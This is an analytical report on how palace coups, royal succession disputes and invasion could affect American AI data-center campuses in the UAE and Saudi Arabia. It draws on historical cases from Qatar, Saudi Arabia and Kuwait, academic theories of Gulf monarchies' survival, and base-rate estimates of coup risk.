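Smith's evidence is about competition and the British withdrawal, so the coup may have had little to do with the change. The change is still relevant to an AI campus because Zayed remained open to foreign business but moved much of it to different foreigners. A new Gulf ruler could likewise want American AI as much as the last one did but prefer another American company.

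By the end of 1974, the governments of Abu Dhabi and Oman had each taken 60 percent of the main companies producing their oil, leaving the foreign shareholders as minority partners. The coups are unlikely to be the cause, because other Gulf states without a recent coup were also taking shares in their oil companies. A foreign partner that keeps its stake through a palace coup can still lose most of it a few years later, when the host government has more bargaining power.

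Hamad had a simpler reason to keep Mobil in Qatar than a need for recognition. He had held much of the emir's authority since 1992, the contracts were already in place, and Qatar could not earn anything from the projects until they were finished. Mobil would probably have stayed even if the 1996 plot had restored Khalifa, who had been emir when the company signed. Hamad did have a strong motive to draw closer to Washington, because he believed his larger neighbors had just tried to overthrow him.

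In Sharjah, by contrast, Britain had Saqr replaced because he was friendly with Nasser, a rival whose influence it wanted to keep out of the Gulf. A palace coup can therefore change a country's foreign partners or prevent such a change. In all three main cases, the winner was on good terms with the foreigners already there. A prince who took power to change partners might behave quite differently.

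Britain no longer chooses rulers in the UAE. In 2003 the ruler of Ras al-Khaimah, one of the smaller emirates, replaced his crown prince, who resisted. Abu Dhabi sent armored vehicles to enforce the decision, according to the Washington Institute's *MbZ and the Future Leadership of the United Arab Emirates* (2019). Abu Dhabi can settle disputes in the other emirates this way, but no other emirate is strong enough to settle one in Abu Dhabi, where Stargate UAE stands.

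### Saudi Arabia in 2017

The Saudi upheaval of 2017 shows what can happen to business when one branch of a ruling family defeats the others, though it was not strictly a palace coup because King Salman kept his throne. On June 21 the king removed his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince and gave the title to his 31-year-old son Mohammed bin Salman.

Bin Nayef ran the interior ministry, with its police and intelligence networks, and had many admirers in foreign intelligence services, but he had lost most of his power by the time he was removed. *Mohammed bin Salman is the Future of Saudi Arabia*, an analysis by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, calls the removal a formality and lists the steps that led up to it.

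| Date | Step | Time before June 21, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Bin Nayef becomes crown prince but loses the separate court that came with the title | About 2 years |
| April 2016 | The religious police, whom his ministry supervises, lose the power to arrest | 14 months |
| April 2017 | A new National Security Center opens under the royal court | 2 months |
| May 2017 | A new counterterrorism center opens, also under the royal court | 1 month |
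| June 2017 | His ministry loses its oversight of prosecutions | Days |

These steps were public, and a foreign company could watch for similar ones. A prince who keeps his title while his budget and agencies move to someone else's office is losing power. But the analysis appeared after the event, and according to its opening, outsiders can judge a Gulf ruling family only by visible results. The 2016 curb on the religious police was also a social reform, and a reader at the time could have seen it as only that.

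The detentions began on November 4, four and a half months later. The authorities rounded up princes, ministers and businessmen on corruption charges and held many of them at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. One was Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, a son of the previous king, who until that day had commanded the National Guard. Most detainees gave up property, shares or cash in exchange for their release, without a public trial. In January 2018 the attorney general put the settlements at more than 400 billion riyals, or about $107 billion, but the government never published a list that would let anyone check the figure.

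The detainees' companies mostly survived under changed ownership. The state took a majority of MBC, a large Arab broadcaster whose chairman was among the detainees, and a big minority stake in the Saudi Binladin Group, a leading construction company. Both kept operating. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the best-known detainee, was released after nearly three months on terms he did not disclose, and he kept control of his investment company, Kingdom Holding. In 2022 he sold about a sixth of it to the sovereign wealth fund chaired by Mohammed bin Salman, which also backs Humain.

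Kingdom Holding owned shares in Citigroup and Twitter and close to half of the Four Seasons hotel company, in which Bill Gates's investment firm held a similar stake. These businesses kept operating during Alwaleed's detention, but for nearly three months the other owners could not know whether he would keep control of his shares or the Saudi state would become their partner.

The experience of Citigroup, Twitter and Four Seasons is only partly reassuring for a data-center operator. Their headquarters were in North America, so the crown prince could take a detainee's shares in them but not their offices. An AI campus would be inside the host state. ExxonMobil, Dow and Total are a closer comparison because they had large plants in Saudi Arabia. They owned these plants jointly with state-controlled Aramco and SABIC, so they could not lose their partner through a prince's arrest.

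### Why the local partner is more exposed

A palace coup is a fight over who controls the state and its income. The foreign company produces some of that income, so the winner has reason to let it keep operating. The company's local partner may be the loser of the coup, or someone who pays him. The winner will want that partner's shares and can often get them with a decree and an arrest, without sending anyone to the company's site.

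G42 would be the exposed partner at Stargate UAE. If the senior royal who controls it fell out with the rest of the family and lost, the winner could install a new chairman and transfer the shares to another prince or a state fund. OpenAI and Oracle would still hold the administrator credentials, and the machines might keep running without interruption. But G42's new owner would become their landlord, and would also control the chips if G42 owns them. Microsoft, which owns part of G42, would be in a similar position to the co-investors in Alwaleed's companies.

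This could turn into a seizure if the new owner demanded access that the old one had never asked for and threatened to cut the power. The operator's protection would then depend heavily on whom it had dealt with. A new ruler can inherit a written contract with a state body, but a private understanding with a prince is worth little after his arrest and may lead investigators to ask what the company did for him.

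## Succession in the UAE and Saudi Arabia today

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, controls G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. The president's son Khaled is his heir and due to rule Abu Dhabi, and a succession could lead to a quarrel between the new ruler and his uncle over business assets. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman dominates both the state and Humain, but nobody is in line to follow him, so a succession could lead to a contest for the throne.

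### How the UAE chooses a president

Each of the UAE's seven emirates chooses its own ruler by its own rules. Under Article 51 of the constitution, the seven rulers meet as the Supreme Council and elect a president and a deputy from among themselves. The constitution does not reserve the presidency for Abu Dhabi (Washington Institute, 2019), though many people believe it does. Article 52 sets a five-year term, and Article 53 gives the council a month to elect a successor when a president dies or resigns.

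The council has filled a vacancy in the presidency twice, each time in about a day. Sheikh Zayed, the founding president, died on November 2, 2004. The ruler of Dubai, who was vice president, served as acting president until the rulers elected Zayed's son Khalifa on November 3. Khalifa died in May 2022. His half-brother Mohamed bin Zayed became ruler of Abu Dhabi, and the council made him president the next day, according to a 2023 review by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSIW).

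The other emirates' rulers have little reason to choose anyone but Abu Dhabi's ruler as president. Abu Dhabi has more than 90 percent of the country's oil reserves, pays for the armed forces and covers the largest share of the federal budget. Succession within Abu Dhabi's ruling family, where the ruler names a crown prince by decree, is therefore what matters for Stargate UAE.

### What the brothers received

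Sheikh Zayed had nineteen sons by several wives. Mohamed bin Zayed is the eldest of six full brothers among them, known as the Bani Fatima after their mother, Fatima bint Mubarak. Khalifa had no full brothers, while the Bani Fatima worked together and by 2009 held several of the most important federal posts. Khalifa later suffered strokes, and Mohamed bin Zayed ran the country for years before he formally became president.

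On March 29, 2023, Mohamed bin Zayed named his son Khaled crown prince. He had taken ten months to do it, which suggested that he first needed an understanding with his brothers, according to Axios's *UAE succession uncertainty put to rest as MBZ names son crown prince*. Some observers had thought Tahnoon might get the post.

Three of Mohamed bin Zayed's brothers received promotions at the same time. Mansour became vice president of the UAE, a title he shares with the ruler of Dubai. Earlier that month he had also become chairman of Mubadala, a large sovereign wealth fund. Tahnoon and Hazza became deputy rulers of Abu Dhabi, and Tahnoon also became chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's largest fund. Moran Zaga, a University of Haifa researcher, told Axios that passing power from father to son would move the brothers' descendants further from power, and that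 Mohamed bin Zayed had therefore compensated the brothers in the same announcement.

Nobody has published the terms of any such bargain, so Zaga's reading rests on the timing. It is still convincing, and it implies that Tahnoon's assets help prevent an open dispute over the succession. A new ruler who took G42 from him would reopen the bargain.

### Who holds the AI assets

Tahnoon was still deputy ruler and national security adviser in late October 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026). That month he chaired a board meeting of MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. Intelligence Online's *La fille du maître-espion d'Abu Dhabi, future princesse de l'IA* (2026) reports that he has begun discreetly placing his children in Abu Dhabi's technology sector, so his family's interest in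 the sector may outlast him.

Khaled's holdings grew sharply in early 2026, when he took over assets that his uncle Tahnoon had overseen. Tahnoon had long chaired ADQ, a state fund worth $263 billion, and ADQ (2025) recorded him leading its board meeting on December 19, 2025. Six weeks later the emirate folded ADQ into L'imad, a new fund that Khaled chairs. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* notes that the announcement did not mention Tahnoon.

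Two of the companies that moved to L'imad, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company and the utility TAQA, could supply power to an AI campus. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi consolidates ADQ assets under new sovereign investor L’IMAD* lists TAQA among L'imad's key assets. If the two companies supply Stargate UAE, Tahnoon's company will be the campus's landlord and Khaled's fund will own much of its power supply.

| Royal | Office | Holding relevant to AI | Latest public sign of control |
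|---|---|---|---|
| Tahnoon bin Zayed | Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser | G42 and MGX | Chaired MGX's board in October 2026 |
| Khaled bin Mohamed | Crown prince of Abu Dhabi | L'imad, with its power companies | Chaired L'imad's board in July 2026 |
| Mansour bin Zayed | Vice president of the UAE | Mubadala, which founded MGX together with G42 | Became Mubadala's chairman in March 2023 |

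The ADQ merger recalls how Mohammed bin Nayef lost his agencies before his title, but Tahnoon still has considerable power. He kept ADIA, which manages $1.18 trillion according to Global Finance's *Sheikh Khaled bin Mohammed bin Zayed*, more than four times what ADQ did. Mohamed bin Zayed may just have been giving his heir economic power while he could still keep the peace.

The merger also shows how quickly Abu Dhabi can move a state asset from one royal to another. It took one resolution by the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which oversees ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and the state oil company. Mohamed bin Zayed headed the council in 2023, and his successor would presumably take it over. G42 would be harder to move this way because it has private shareholders, including Microsoft.

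The two camps overlap in places. *Abu Dhabi names board for new sovereign investment firm L’IMAD*, by Varghese, reports that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala under Mansour, also sits on L'imad's board. Khaled appears with Emirati and Greek representatives in a G42 photograph from Athens, published in *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece* (Nagraj, 2026). He is evidently willing to promote his uncle's company abroad, though his presence at a ceremony is weak evidence about who makes its decisions.

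### How the 2019 scenarios turned out

In 2019, when Khalifa was very ill, the Washington Institute considered whether Mohamed bin Zayed might become ruler of Abu Dhabi without becoming president. Blocking him would have required four of the seven rulers. The Institute saw signs of discontent in Sharjah, Fujairah and Ras al-Khaimah, and suggested the ruler of Dubai as a possible compromise candidate. After Khalifa died in 2022, the rulers elected Mohamed bin Zayed within a day.

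The study also described Khaled's time as head of state security as unsuccessful and questioned his work ethic. If one of Mohamed bin Zayed's full brothers succeeded him, the study rated Mansour the most likely choice. It also considered Khaled's younger brother Dhiyab and Mohamed's half-brother Saif bin Zayed, who had been interior minister since 2004.

Mohamed bin Zayed chose Khaled anyway. AGSIW describes a long preparation in which Khaled ran state security, became deputy national security adviser and joined the boards that govern Abu Dhabi and its economy. He now chairs the Executive Council, the emirate's main governing body. In AGSIW's view, the 2023 decrees settled the succession and made a smooth handover more likely.

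The choice of Khaled doesn't fully answer the 2019 doubts, which were about who would take over if his father were gone. So far Khaled has had his father's protection. Abu Dhabi's history also gives some grounds for caution. Zaga told Axios that successions there had often caused serious rifts, with power passing at various times to brothers, nephews, cousins and sons.

### If Mohamed bin Zayed died suddenly

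Mohamed bin Zayed is 65. Suppose he died suddenly and Khaled wanted to take control of G42 before its American export permission expires in April 2027, but Tahnoon refused to give it up.

Khaled would become ruler of Abu Dhabi at once. The UAE now has two vice presidents, the ruler of Dubai and Mansour. The ruler of Dubai would probably act as president, as his predecessor did in 2004, because Mansour is not a member of the Supreme Council. The rulers would probably elect Khaled president within days. They could legally wait up to a month, but a long wait would be the first public sign that something was wrong.

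It is unclear from public reporting who commands the Presidential Guard, the force closest to the ruling family. The guards would most likely follow Khaled, especially if his uncles pledged loyalty to him as they did in 2023. Tahnoon's post as national security adviser gives him influence over the intelligence services, but a new president could replace him. If Tahnoon refused to pledge loyalty, commanders might have to choose between him and Khaled, which would be much more serious than a dispute over a company.

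Peng Xiao probably signs for G42. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) identifies him as group chief executive. Xiao would keep signing as long as Tahnoon controlled the company. Khaled could put pressure on G42 through its power supply, permits and government contracts. Tahnoon could answer that he had the engineers, the relationships in Washington and the trust of the American companies. Both men would know that the campus is worth little without American chips and software.

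For OpenAI and Oracle, the early signs would probably look like ordinary bureaucracy. Approvals would slow down, or two offices would each insist that requests go through them. An official announcement might then name a new G42 chairman without explanation. Tahnoon's last reported ADQ board meeting came six weeks before the merger, so there could be little public warning. A demand for administrator credentials would be a much clearer danger sign, whichever prince it came from. The operator would have to decide in advance who could refuse it.

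The most orderly outcome would be another bargain like the one in 2023. Tahnoon would give up some or all of G42 and keep ADIA or receive something else of value. This would be easier to arrange while Mohamed bin Zayed is alive to enforce it. An operator could protect itself by asking the government of Abu Dhabi for a written guarantee, so that its rights would not depend on Tahnoon. The proposed sale of a majority of G42 to American companies would also help, since neither prince could then hand over the company on his own.

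A seizure of the machines themselves is less likely, because either prince would risk losing his American suppliers by trying.

### Saudi Arabia's rules and who makes them

King Salman is 90 and rarely appears in public. *A Fourth Saudi State* (Steinberg, 2026) cites many reports that he has had at least one stroke and has dementia. He still issues decrees, but they are not good evidence of his health because others can prepare them for him. On October 29, 2026, for example, he filled a post at the Board of Grievances, the kingdom's administrative court (Arab News, *King Salman appoints Sheikh Abdulmohsen bin Mohammed bin Abdullah Al-Mayouf to Board*, 2026).

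Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of 1992 lets the king choose a crown prince from among the descendants of the state's founder, King Abdulaziz. In 2007 King Abdullah added the Allegiance Council, a body of family members that was supposed to choose later crown princes in consultation with the king. When Mohammed bin Salman replaced his cousin as crown prince in 2017, the council ratified the change.

At the same time, King Salman amended the Basic Law to require that the king and the crown prince come from different branches of the family once the throne has passed beyond the founder's sons. Salman is one of those sons, so he was free to name his own son. But when Mohammed bin Salman becomes king, he cannot name one of his brothers or children unless he changes the law. Brown (2017), in *All in the Family*, reads the rule as a promise to the rest of the family that they still have a share in the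 throne.

Brown doubts that the promise is worth much, since a king who can amend the law once can do it again. He cites a 2014 decree in which King Abdullah made his half-brother Muqrin deputy crown prince and forbade anyone to change the decree. Abdullah died the next year, Muqrin became crown prince, and King Salman removed him within months.

Mohammed bin Salman, who is 41, is almost certain to be the next king. Steinberg describes how Prince Mohammed took control of the defense ministry, the interior ministry and the National Guard, and with them all the kingdom's armed forces. The domestic intelligence service now answers to the royal court, and through it to him. He and a few close associates also control the sovereign wealth fund behind Humain. Steinberg concludes that no rival prince has had the means to stage a coup since November 2017.

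Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has no designated successor. The king renewed the cabinet in August 2026 and kept every minister in place, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). By early December there was still no deputy crown prince.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters. *Rumours swirl over Saudi succession* (England, 2025), a Financial Times article, quotes the former American diplomat David Rundell, who calls this a "key-man risk" because so much depends on one person. Bernard Haykel of Princeton University is less worried. He expects Mohammed bin Salman to name a crown prince on the day he becomes king or soon after, and believes the prince would have discussed the choice with senior relatives.

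The two views are compatible, since Haykel describes what happens if the crown prince outlives his father and Rundell worries about what happens if he doesn't. The way the crown prince has consolidated power makes the scenario Rundell fears worse. Steinberg says the officials around the crown prince depend entirely on his favor, so they are loyal while he is alive but will have no protector when he dies.

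### If Mohammed bin Salman died before naming an heir

A sudden death is less likely at 41 than at 65, but it could still happen through illness, an accident or an assassination. A nephew murdered King Faisal in 1975. What followed would depend on whether King Salman was still alive.

If King Salman were still on the throne, he could name a new crown prince by decree. The rule that the king and crown prince must come from different branches of the family would not yet apply, because a son of the founder would still be king. Salman could therefore choose Prince Khalid bin Salman, the defense minister and Mohammed bin Salman's younger brother. Another of the king's sons, Prince Abdulaziz, runs the energy ministry and also took over industry in July 2026, according to Arab News' *King Salman issues royal decrees* (2026). But because of the king's condition, other princes might suspect his courtiers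 of writing the decree and refuse to accept it.

If Mohammed bin Salman became king and died before naming a crown prince, the Allegiance Council would choose his successor. Its founding law covers a similar case, in which the king and crown prince die at the same time. A temporary council of five then runs the state while the Allegiance Council chooses a king within seven days. Nobody has used this procedure, and the Allegiance Council has so far approved choices made by a living king.

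The armed forces would have no single commander below the throne. England names three princes as possible heirs. Khalid leads the regular military, Prince Abdullah bin Bandar leads the National Guard, and Prince Turki bin Mohammed bin Fahd is an adviser at the royal court. The Royal Guard would matter greatly in the first hours because it protects the king, and only the king can sign the decree. Public reporting does not make clear who leads it.

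Humain would lose its most powerful backer. Its chief executive could keep signing routine contracts, and Yasir al-Rumayyan, who runs the sovereign wealth fund day to day, could probably keep releasing money for a time. But both would expect the next ruler to review their positions, so large commitments would probably stop. Investors considering Humain's $2.5 billion fundraising would have good reason to wait.

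A foreign operator would have little or no tactical warning of the death, but it could learn a lot in the next day or two. The most reassuring sign would be a quick decree naming an heir, followed by a public pledge of loyalty from both Khalid and Abdullah bin Bandar. If a day passed without either, the operator should assume the princes were still bargaining and be ready to revoke credentials and move its staff. If troops from the two services took up separate positions around Riyadh, the operator would have waited too long.

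Even then, the princes would fight over palaces, ministries and television stations, and a data center would matter much less to them. The AI facility that Amazon is developing with Humain near Riyadh would be more at risk afterwards, when the winner decided which of his predecessor's projects and partners to keep.

The simplest way to prevent all this would be to appoint a deputy crown prince now. King Salman appointed two in 2015, first Mohammed bin Nayef and then Mohammed bin Salman. But Mohammed bin Salman later overthrew Mohammed bin Nayef, so he knows from experience that a deputy can be a threat. Rundell thinks it is in Mohammed bin Salman's immediate political interest not to choose one.

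## Why the Gulf ruling families have stayed in power

The winner of a succession dispute in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh will almost certainly belong to the same family as the loser. Nobody inside the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman) has overthrown a ruling family since 1971, when Britain withdrew its forces from the region. A company that builds an AI campus there is counting on the ruling family to stay in power. Scholars mostly credit the families' survival to oil money, relatives in the key ministries, alliances at home and foreign protection. Some of these supports look weaker than they did ten years ago.

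### Oil money

A rentier state gets most of its income from abroad, for example by selling oil, rather than by taxing its people. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, adds that only a few people produce this income and that the government is its main recipient. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue but employed no more than 2 to 3 percent of the workforce. Governments passed the money on through public jobs, free services and land purchases at prices that had little to do with the market. Beblawi argues that citizens demanded less say in politics because they paid virtually no tax. Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi's co-editor on a book about rentier states, distinguishes "allocation" states, which hand out income from abroad, from "production" states, which have to tax their own economies.

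This theory has trouble explaining why monarchies fell in Iraq in 1958, Libya in 1969 and Iran in 1979, since all three countries had oil. Egypt, which lost its king in 1952, is less of a problem because it did not depend on oil revenue. In Egypt, Iraq and Libya, army officers took power in coups, and a theory about why taxpayers demand a vote is little help in predicting what officers will do.

### Relatives in the key ministries

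Michael Herb's *All in the Family* (1999) explains why coups are difficult in what it calls dynastic monarchies, where the ruler's relatives hold the most important offices of state. An officer planning a coup has to overcome ministers and commanders who have a great deal to lose if the dynasty falls. Princes who are passed over for the throne still get posts, so they have little reason to help outsiders. The family can also remove a bad ruler itself, as the Saudi princes did with King Saud in 1964.

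The fallen monarchies fit this argument well. Herb classes Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran as non-dynastic, meaning that the king had to balance the army, the parliament and the parties against one another and fell when he no longer could. Jordan and Morocco are also non-dynastic and have survived, but Allen McDuffee, reviewing the book, notes an attempted revolution in Jordan in 1957 and an attempt by Moroccan air force pilots to shoot down their king's plane in 1972. Oman fits less well because Sultan Qaboos did not fill the state with relatives, and McDuffee thinks oil money better explains the country's stability.

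Herb thinks the effect of oil money is exaggerated. He argues that Gulf citizens believe the oil is already theirs, so they don't feel they owe the ruler loyalty for a share of it, and those who get less than others may resent it. But he also writes that dynastic monarchy occurs in its full form only in oil-rich countries, which makes it very hard to tell whether dynastic monarchy or oil did more to keep these families in power.

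### Coalitions and foreign protectors

Yom and Gause (2012), in *Resilient Royals*, doubt that anything about monarchy itself protects a ruler, because as many Arab monarchies have fallen since the 1950s as have survived. They credit broad coalitions of supporters (merchants, clerics and tribes, for example), oil or aid money to keep those supporters loyal, and foreign patrons who intervene as a last resort. Each of the eight Arab monarchies had at least two of these supports in 2012, which they consider enough to explain its survival. By their account, the kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya never built such coalitions, either because they faced no serious early threat or because they trusted foreigners to deal with one.

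Iran is harder to explain this way, because the shah fell despite having oil money and American backing. King Idris of Libya also had oil, and American and British troops were stationed in his country, but they stayed in their bases while army officers took power. A foreign patron is useful to a ruler only if it is willing to fight and has time to decide.

### Bahrain in 2011

Bahrain's ruling family, the Al Khalifa, is Sunni, while most citizens are Shia. The family had some oil money and strong foreign allies, but its coalition did not extend to the Shia majority. In February 2011, during the Arab uprisings, well over 100,000 people marched in a country with fewer than 570,000 citizens. Most protesters wanted a constitutional monarchy, and a growing minority wanted to abolish the monarchy.

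In March the Gulf Cooperation Council, an alliance of six monarchies, sent about 1,500 soldiers and police to Bahrain, mostly Saudi troops and Emirati police. According to Yom and Gause, their presence deterred new protests and freed Bahraini forces to arrest leading dissidents.

The two scholars also think that family rule made the crisis worse. Powerful relatives of the king, including the prime minister and the military chief, refused to let him appoint a new cabinet, and this turned some protesters against the monarchy itself. Herb (2012), in *Monarchism matters*, answers that a family regime with such powerful friends was unlikely to lose power altogether. Both points can be true, since relatives who block reform also have good reason not to defect. Nobody can know whether the Al Khalifa would have survived without the foreign troops.

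The richer monarchies spent heavily to discourage protest. Kuwait gave every citizen $3,500 in cash, and Saudi Arabia committed $130 billion to jobs, salaries and development. Herb doubts that this spending was decisive, because Morocco and Jordan kept their kings with hardly any oil, while oil-rich Libya rose against Muammar Qaddafi. According to *Rantiye devlet Kuramı ve Arap Ayaklanmaları*, Bahrain and Libya were the only rentier states with widespread uprisings, and outside intervention ended both, supporting the regime in Bahrain and opposing it in Libya.

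In 2011, Saudi Arabia had about a month to decide how to respond to the unrest in Bahrain. If officers seized power in a day, as they did in Libya in 1969, a foreign protector would have to remove a new government instead of supporting the old one. The monarchies' survival in 2011 is therefore weak evidence that they would survive a coup. Lawrence (2023), in *Why Monarchies Still Reign*, finds that monarchies are less likely than other autocracies to fall to revolutionary protest, but just as vulnerable to regime change overall, because coups and wars bring them down too.

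### Why Christopher Davidson's forecast failed

In *After the Sheikhs* (2012), Christopher Davidson, a Gulf specialist at Durham University, predicted that most of the Gulf monarchies, at least in their present form, would be "gone within the next two to five years". He thought Saudi Arabia might implode within two years. The five years ended in 2017, and all six ruling families are still in power.

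Davidson expected growing populations to make it too expensive for the rulers to buy people's consent, while education and social media made people harder to control. In the interview *After the Sheiks* (Doherty, 2014), he cited the rulers' turn to police-state methods, which they had previously used much less, as the most telling sign that the end was near.

The pressures Davidson described were real, but the families had more money and time than he allowed for. When oil prices fell by more than half after mid-2014, the governments got by on borrowing and reserves. Davidson saw repression as a sign of weakness, but it mostly worked. Insight Turkey's *After the Sheikhs*, a review of the book, adds that he never explained how the collapse would happen when the opposition was poorly organized and had no leaders. He also expected a succession crisis in Saudi Arabia, where the crown was passing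 from one old brother to the next, but Mohammed bin Salman ended that problem by pushing the older princes aside.

The forecast was also somewhat flexible. By 2014 Davidson was saying that the monarchies would be gone "or will be under severe pressure", and that a peaceful move to constitutional monarchy was possible. No Gulf monarchy has made that move either.

In *After the Sheikhs*, another review, Sinclair recalls that the writer Fred Halliday also wrongly predicted in 1974 that the Gulf monarchs would soon fall. In 1978, the CIA's analysts made the opposite mistake when they failed to foresee the shah's fall. An operator shouldn't put much trust in anyone who gives a date for a monarchy's collapse or rules it out.

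### Mohammed bin Salman and the sharing of power

Herb's argument depends on the ruling family sharing power, which the Saudi family no longer does. Steinberg describes how, for decades before 2015, a dozen or more princes made the most important decisions by consensus. Mohammed bin Salman now makes them himself. In 2020 he detained the king's brother Ahmad and the former crown prince Mohammed bin Nayef over an alleged coup plot. Responsible Statecraft (2020) argued that this violated every principle the family had followed to survive. In The New Arab's *Game of Thobes*, Davidson similarly described a fairly solid dynastic monarchy turning into something "more brittle".

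Alshateri (2021), who taught at the UAE's National Defense College, disagrees in *From Sheikhs to Sultanism*, a review of a later book by Davidson. Alshateri argues that modern states are too complex for one man to run, and that a ruler who breaks too far with custom gives his relatives a reason to remove him. The second point is hard to apply to Saudi Arabia, where the relatives best placed to remove the ruler have been under arrest or out of office for years.

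A better defense is that Saudi princes still run the defense ministry and the National Guard, so an officer attempting a coup would still have to overcome the family. But these princes owe their posts to the crown prince, and the family has probably lost its ability to replace a bad king. Abu Dhabi is closer to Herb's model, because the president's brothers still hold major offices and funds. Bahrain has moved toward passing the throne from father to son. Brown calls this a dangerous departure in Herb's terms, because it leaves whole branches of the family with no hope of ruling.

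### American protection after the 2026 war

Yom and Gause warned in 2012 that the monarchies were highly vulnerable to changes in energy prices and in what outside powers wanted. The 2026 war with Iran affected both. It disrupted oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz and by June had left Gulf confidence in American protection "deeply shaken", according to Nakhoul (2026), in *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war*.

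Still, all six ruling families stayed in power through more than three months of war. Failing to stop missiles is also different from failing to protect a ruler from his own people, and in 2011 Saudi Arabia and the UAE, not the United States, sent forces to Bahrain. Doubts about American protection matter more for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, because no neighbor is strong enough to rescue them.

### How often Gulf dynasties fall

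A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened per country per year. No dynasty in the six Gulf monarchies has been overthrown from within in the 55 years since 1971, a total of 330 country-years. The true risk could still be well above zero. If it were 0.9 percent a year, the chance of no overthrow in 330 country-years would be about 5 percent (0.991 to the power of 330). Zero events are therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.9 percent a year. Dividing three by the number of country-years gives approximately the same upper limit.

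For one state, the ceiling of 0.9 percent a year comes to about 9 percent over ten years. One could get a best guess from Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. It gives about 0.3 percent a year, or 3 percent over ten years.

Both figures are calculated as if the 330 country-years were independent. But the families share an oil market and a protector, and the American think tank FPRI (2016) describes how the Arab monarchies have coordinated their policies since 2011. These ties help them in most years, but they also mean that one disaster could hit several families at once. Davidson (2013), in *The Arab Sunset*, warns that if the weakest monarchy fell, others could follow. If all six always stood or fell together, there would be only 55 observations, and the ceiling would be 3/55, or about 5.5 percent a year and more than 40 percent over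 ten years. The right figure is somewhere in between, but we can't determine it from these data.

Another problem is that these six states are in the count because they survived. South Arabia, a British-built federation of sheikhdoms and sultanates, resembled the UAE but had no oil, and collapsed when Britain left in 1967. Yom and Gause list eight monarchies in the wider region that fell between 1952 and 1979, including South Arabia. Those eight and the eight Arab monarchies that survive add up to roughly 330 country-years in that period, counting each from 1952 even though several were not yet independent. Eight falls in 330 country-years is 2.4 percent a year. That rate is probably too high for today's Gulf states, which are richer and mostly have more relatives in government, but nobody in 1952 could have known which monarchies would last.

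The ceiling of 0.9 percent a year also depends on counting only overthrows from within. Iraq drove out Kuwait's ruling family for about seven months in 1990 and 1991, and counting that as an overthrow would raise the ceiling to 1.4 percent.

### Counting palace coups

Palace coups are more common, but the number depends on which cases and years we include. Qatar's coups of 1972 and 1995 clearly qualify. Kuwait in 2006 is a borderline case, because the new emir was seriously ill and parliament voted to remove him within days. Starting the count in 1964 adds King Saud's removal that year and the coups in Abu Dhabi in 1966 and Oman in 1970.

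| What we count | Events | Country-years | Rate per year | Chance over ten years for one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynasties overthrown from within since 1971 | 0 | 330 | Up to 0.9% | Up to 9% |
| Palace coups since 1971, without Kuwait 2006 | 2 | 330 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Palace coups since 1971, with Kuwait 2006 | 3 | 330 | 0.9% | 9% |
| Palace coups since 1964, with Kuwait 2006 | 6 | 372 | 1.6% | 15% |

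These rates are also very uncertain because there are so few events. Two coups in 330 country-years are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to 1.9 percent a year, or about 17 percent over ten years. Both coups took place in Qatar. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have had none at the national level since 1971, but that is only 110 country-years, too few to show that they are safer.

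The table leaves out failed plots, murders that didn't bring the killer's side to power, and fights within a single emirate. In 2010, for example, the former crown prince of Ras al-Khaimah occupied his old palace with about 150 armed guards after his father died. The UAE sent tanks to the edge of the emirate and installed his brother. The table also leaves out the removal of crown princes, such as Mohammed bin Nayef in 2017. A foreign company could also lose its local partner through any of these events, so its risk of losing one is higher than the palace-coup rate.

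## Kuwait 1990: occupation and captured infrastructure

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, took the whole country within days and held it until an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991. The Iraqis flew Kuwaiti airliners home, looted laboratories and hospitals, and blew up oil wells as they left. The occupation is the closest precedent for a foreign army capturing an AI campus in the Gulf. But most of what Iraq took belonged to the Kuwaiti state, so the case is better evidence of what an army does with valuable equipment than of how it treats a foreign operator.

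### The build-up in July

Kuwait had decades of strategic warning. Iraq claimed the country when it became independent in 1961, and Britain sent troops to protect it. By 1990 Iraq was deep in debt, partly to Kuwait, from its eight-year war with Iran. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait of holding down the oil price by pumping too much.

American planners had considered an invasion in some detail. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated a scenario for one in August 1989, according to a DIA chronology posted by the Federation of American Scientists. From July 20 to 28, 1990, the US military command for the Middle East tested its plan for defending the Arabian Peninsula while the Iraqi army gathered north of Kuwait. Even so, analysts had judged over the previous year that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. According to a later CIA paper, they assumed that Iraq needed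 several years to recover from its war with Iran.

Tactical warning began on July 17, sixteen days before the invasion, when Saddam publicly condemned Kuwait and the UAE over oil and American agencies received their first unconfirmed reports of a troop build-up. That week Iraq also made public a letter to the Arab League that accused Kuwait of stealing Iraqi oil and likened this to military aggression. By July 22 the DIA had reports of more than 3,000 military vehicles on the road south from Baghdad. By July 25 Iraq had mobilized over 100,000 troops on the border, according to Al-Monitor (2015).

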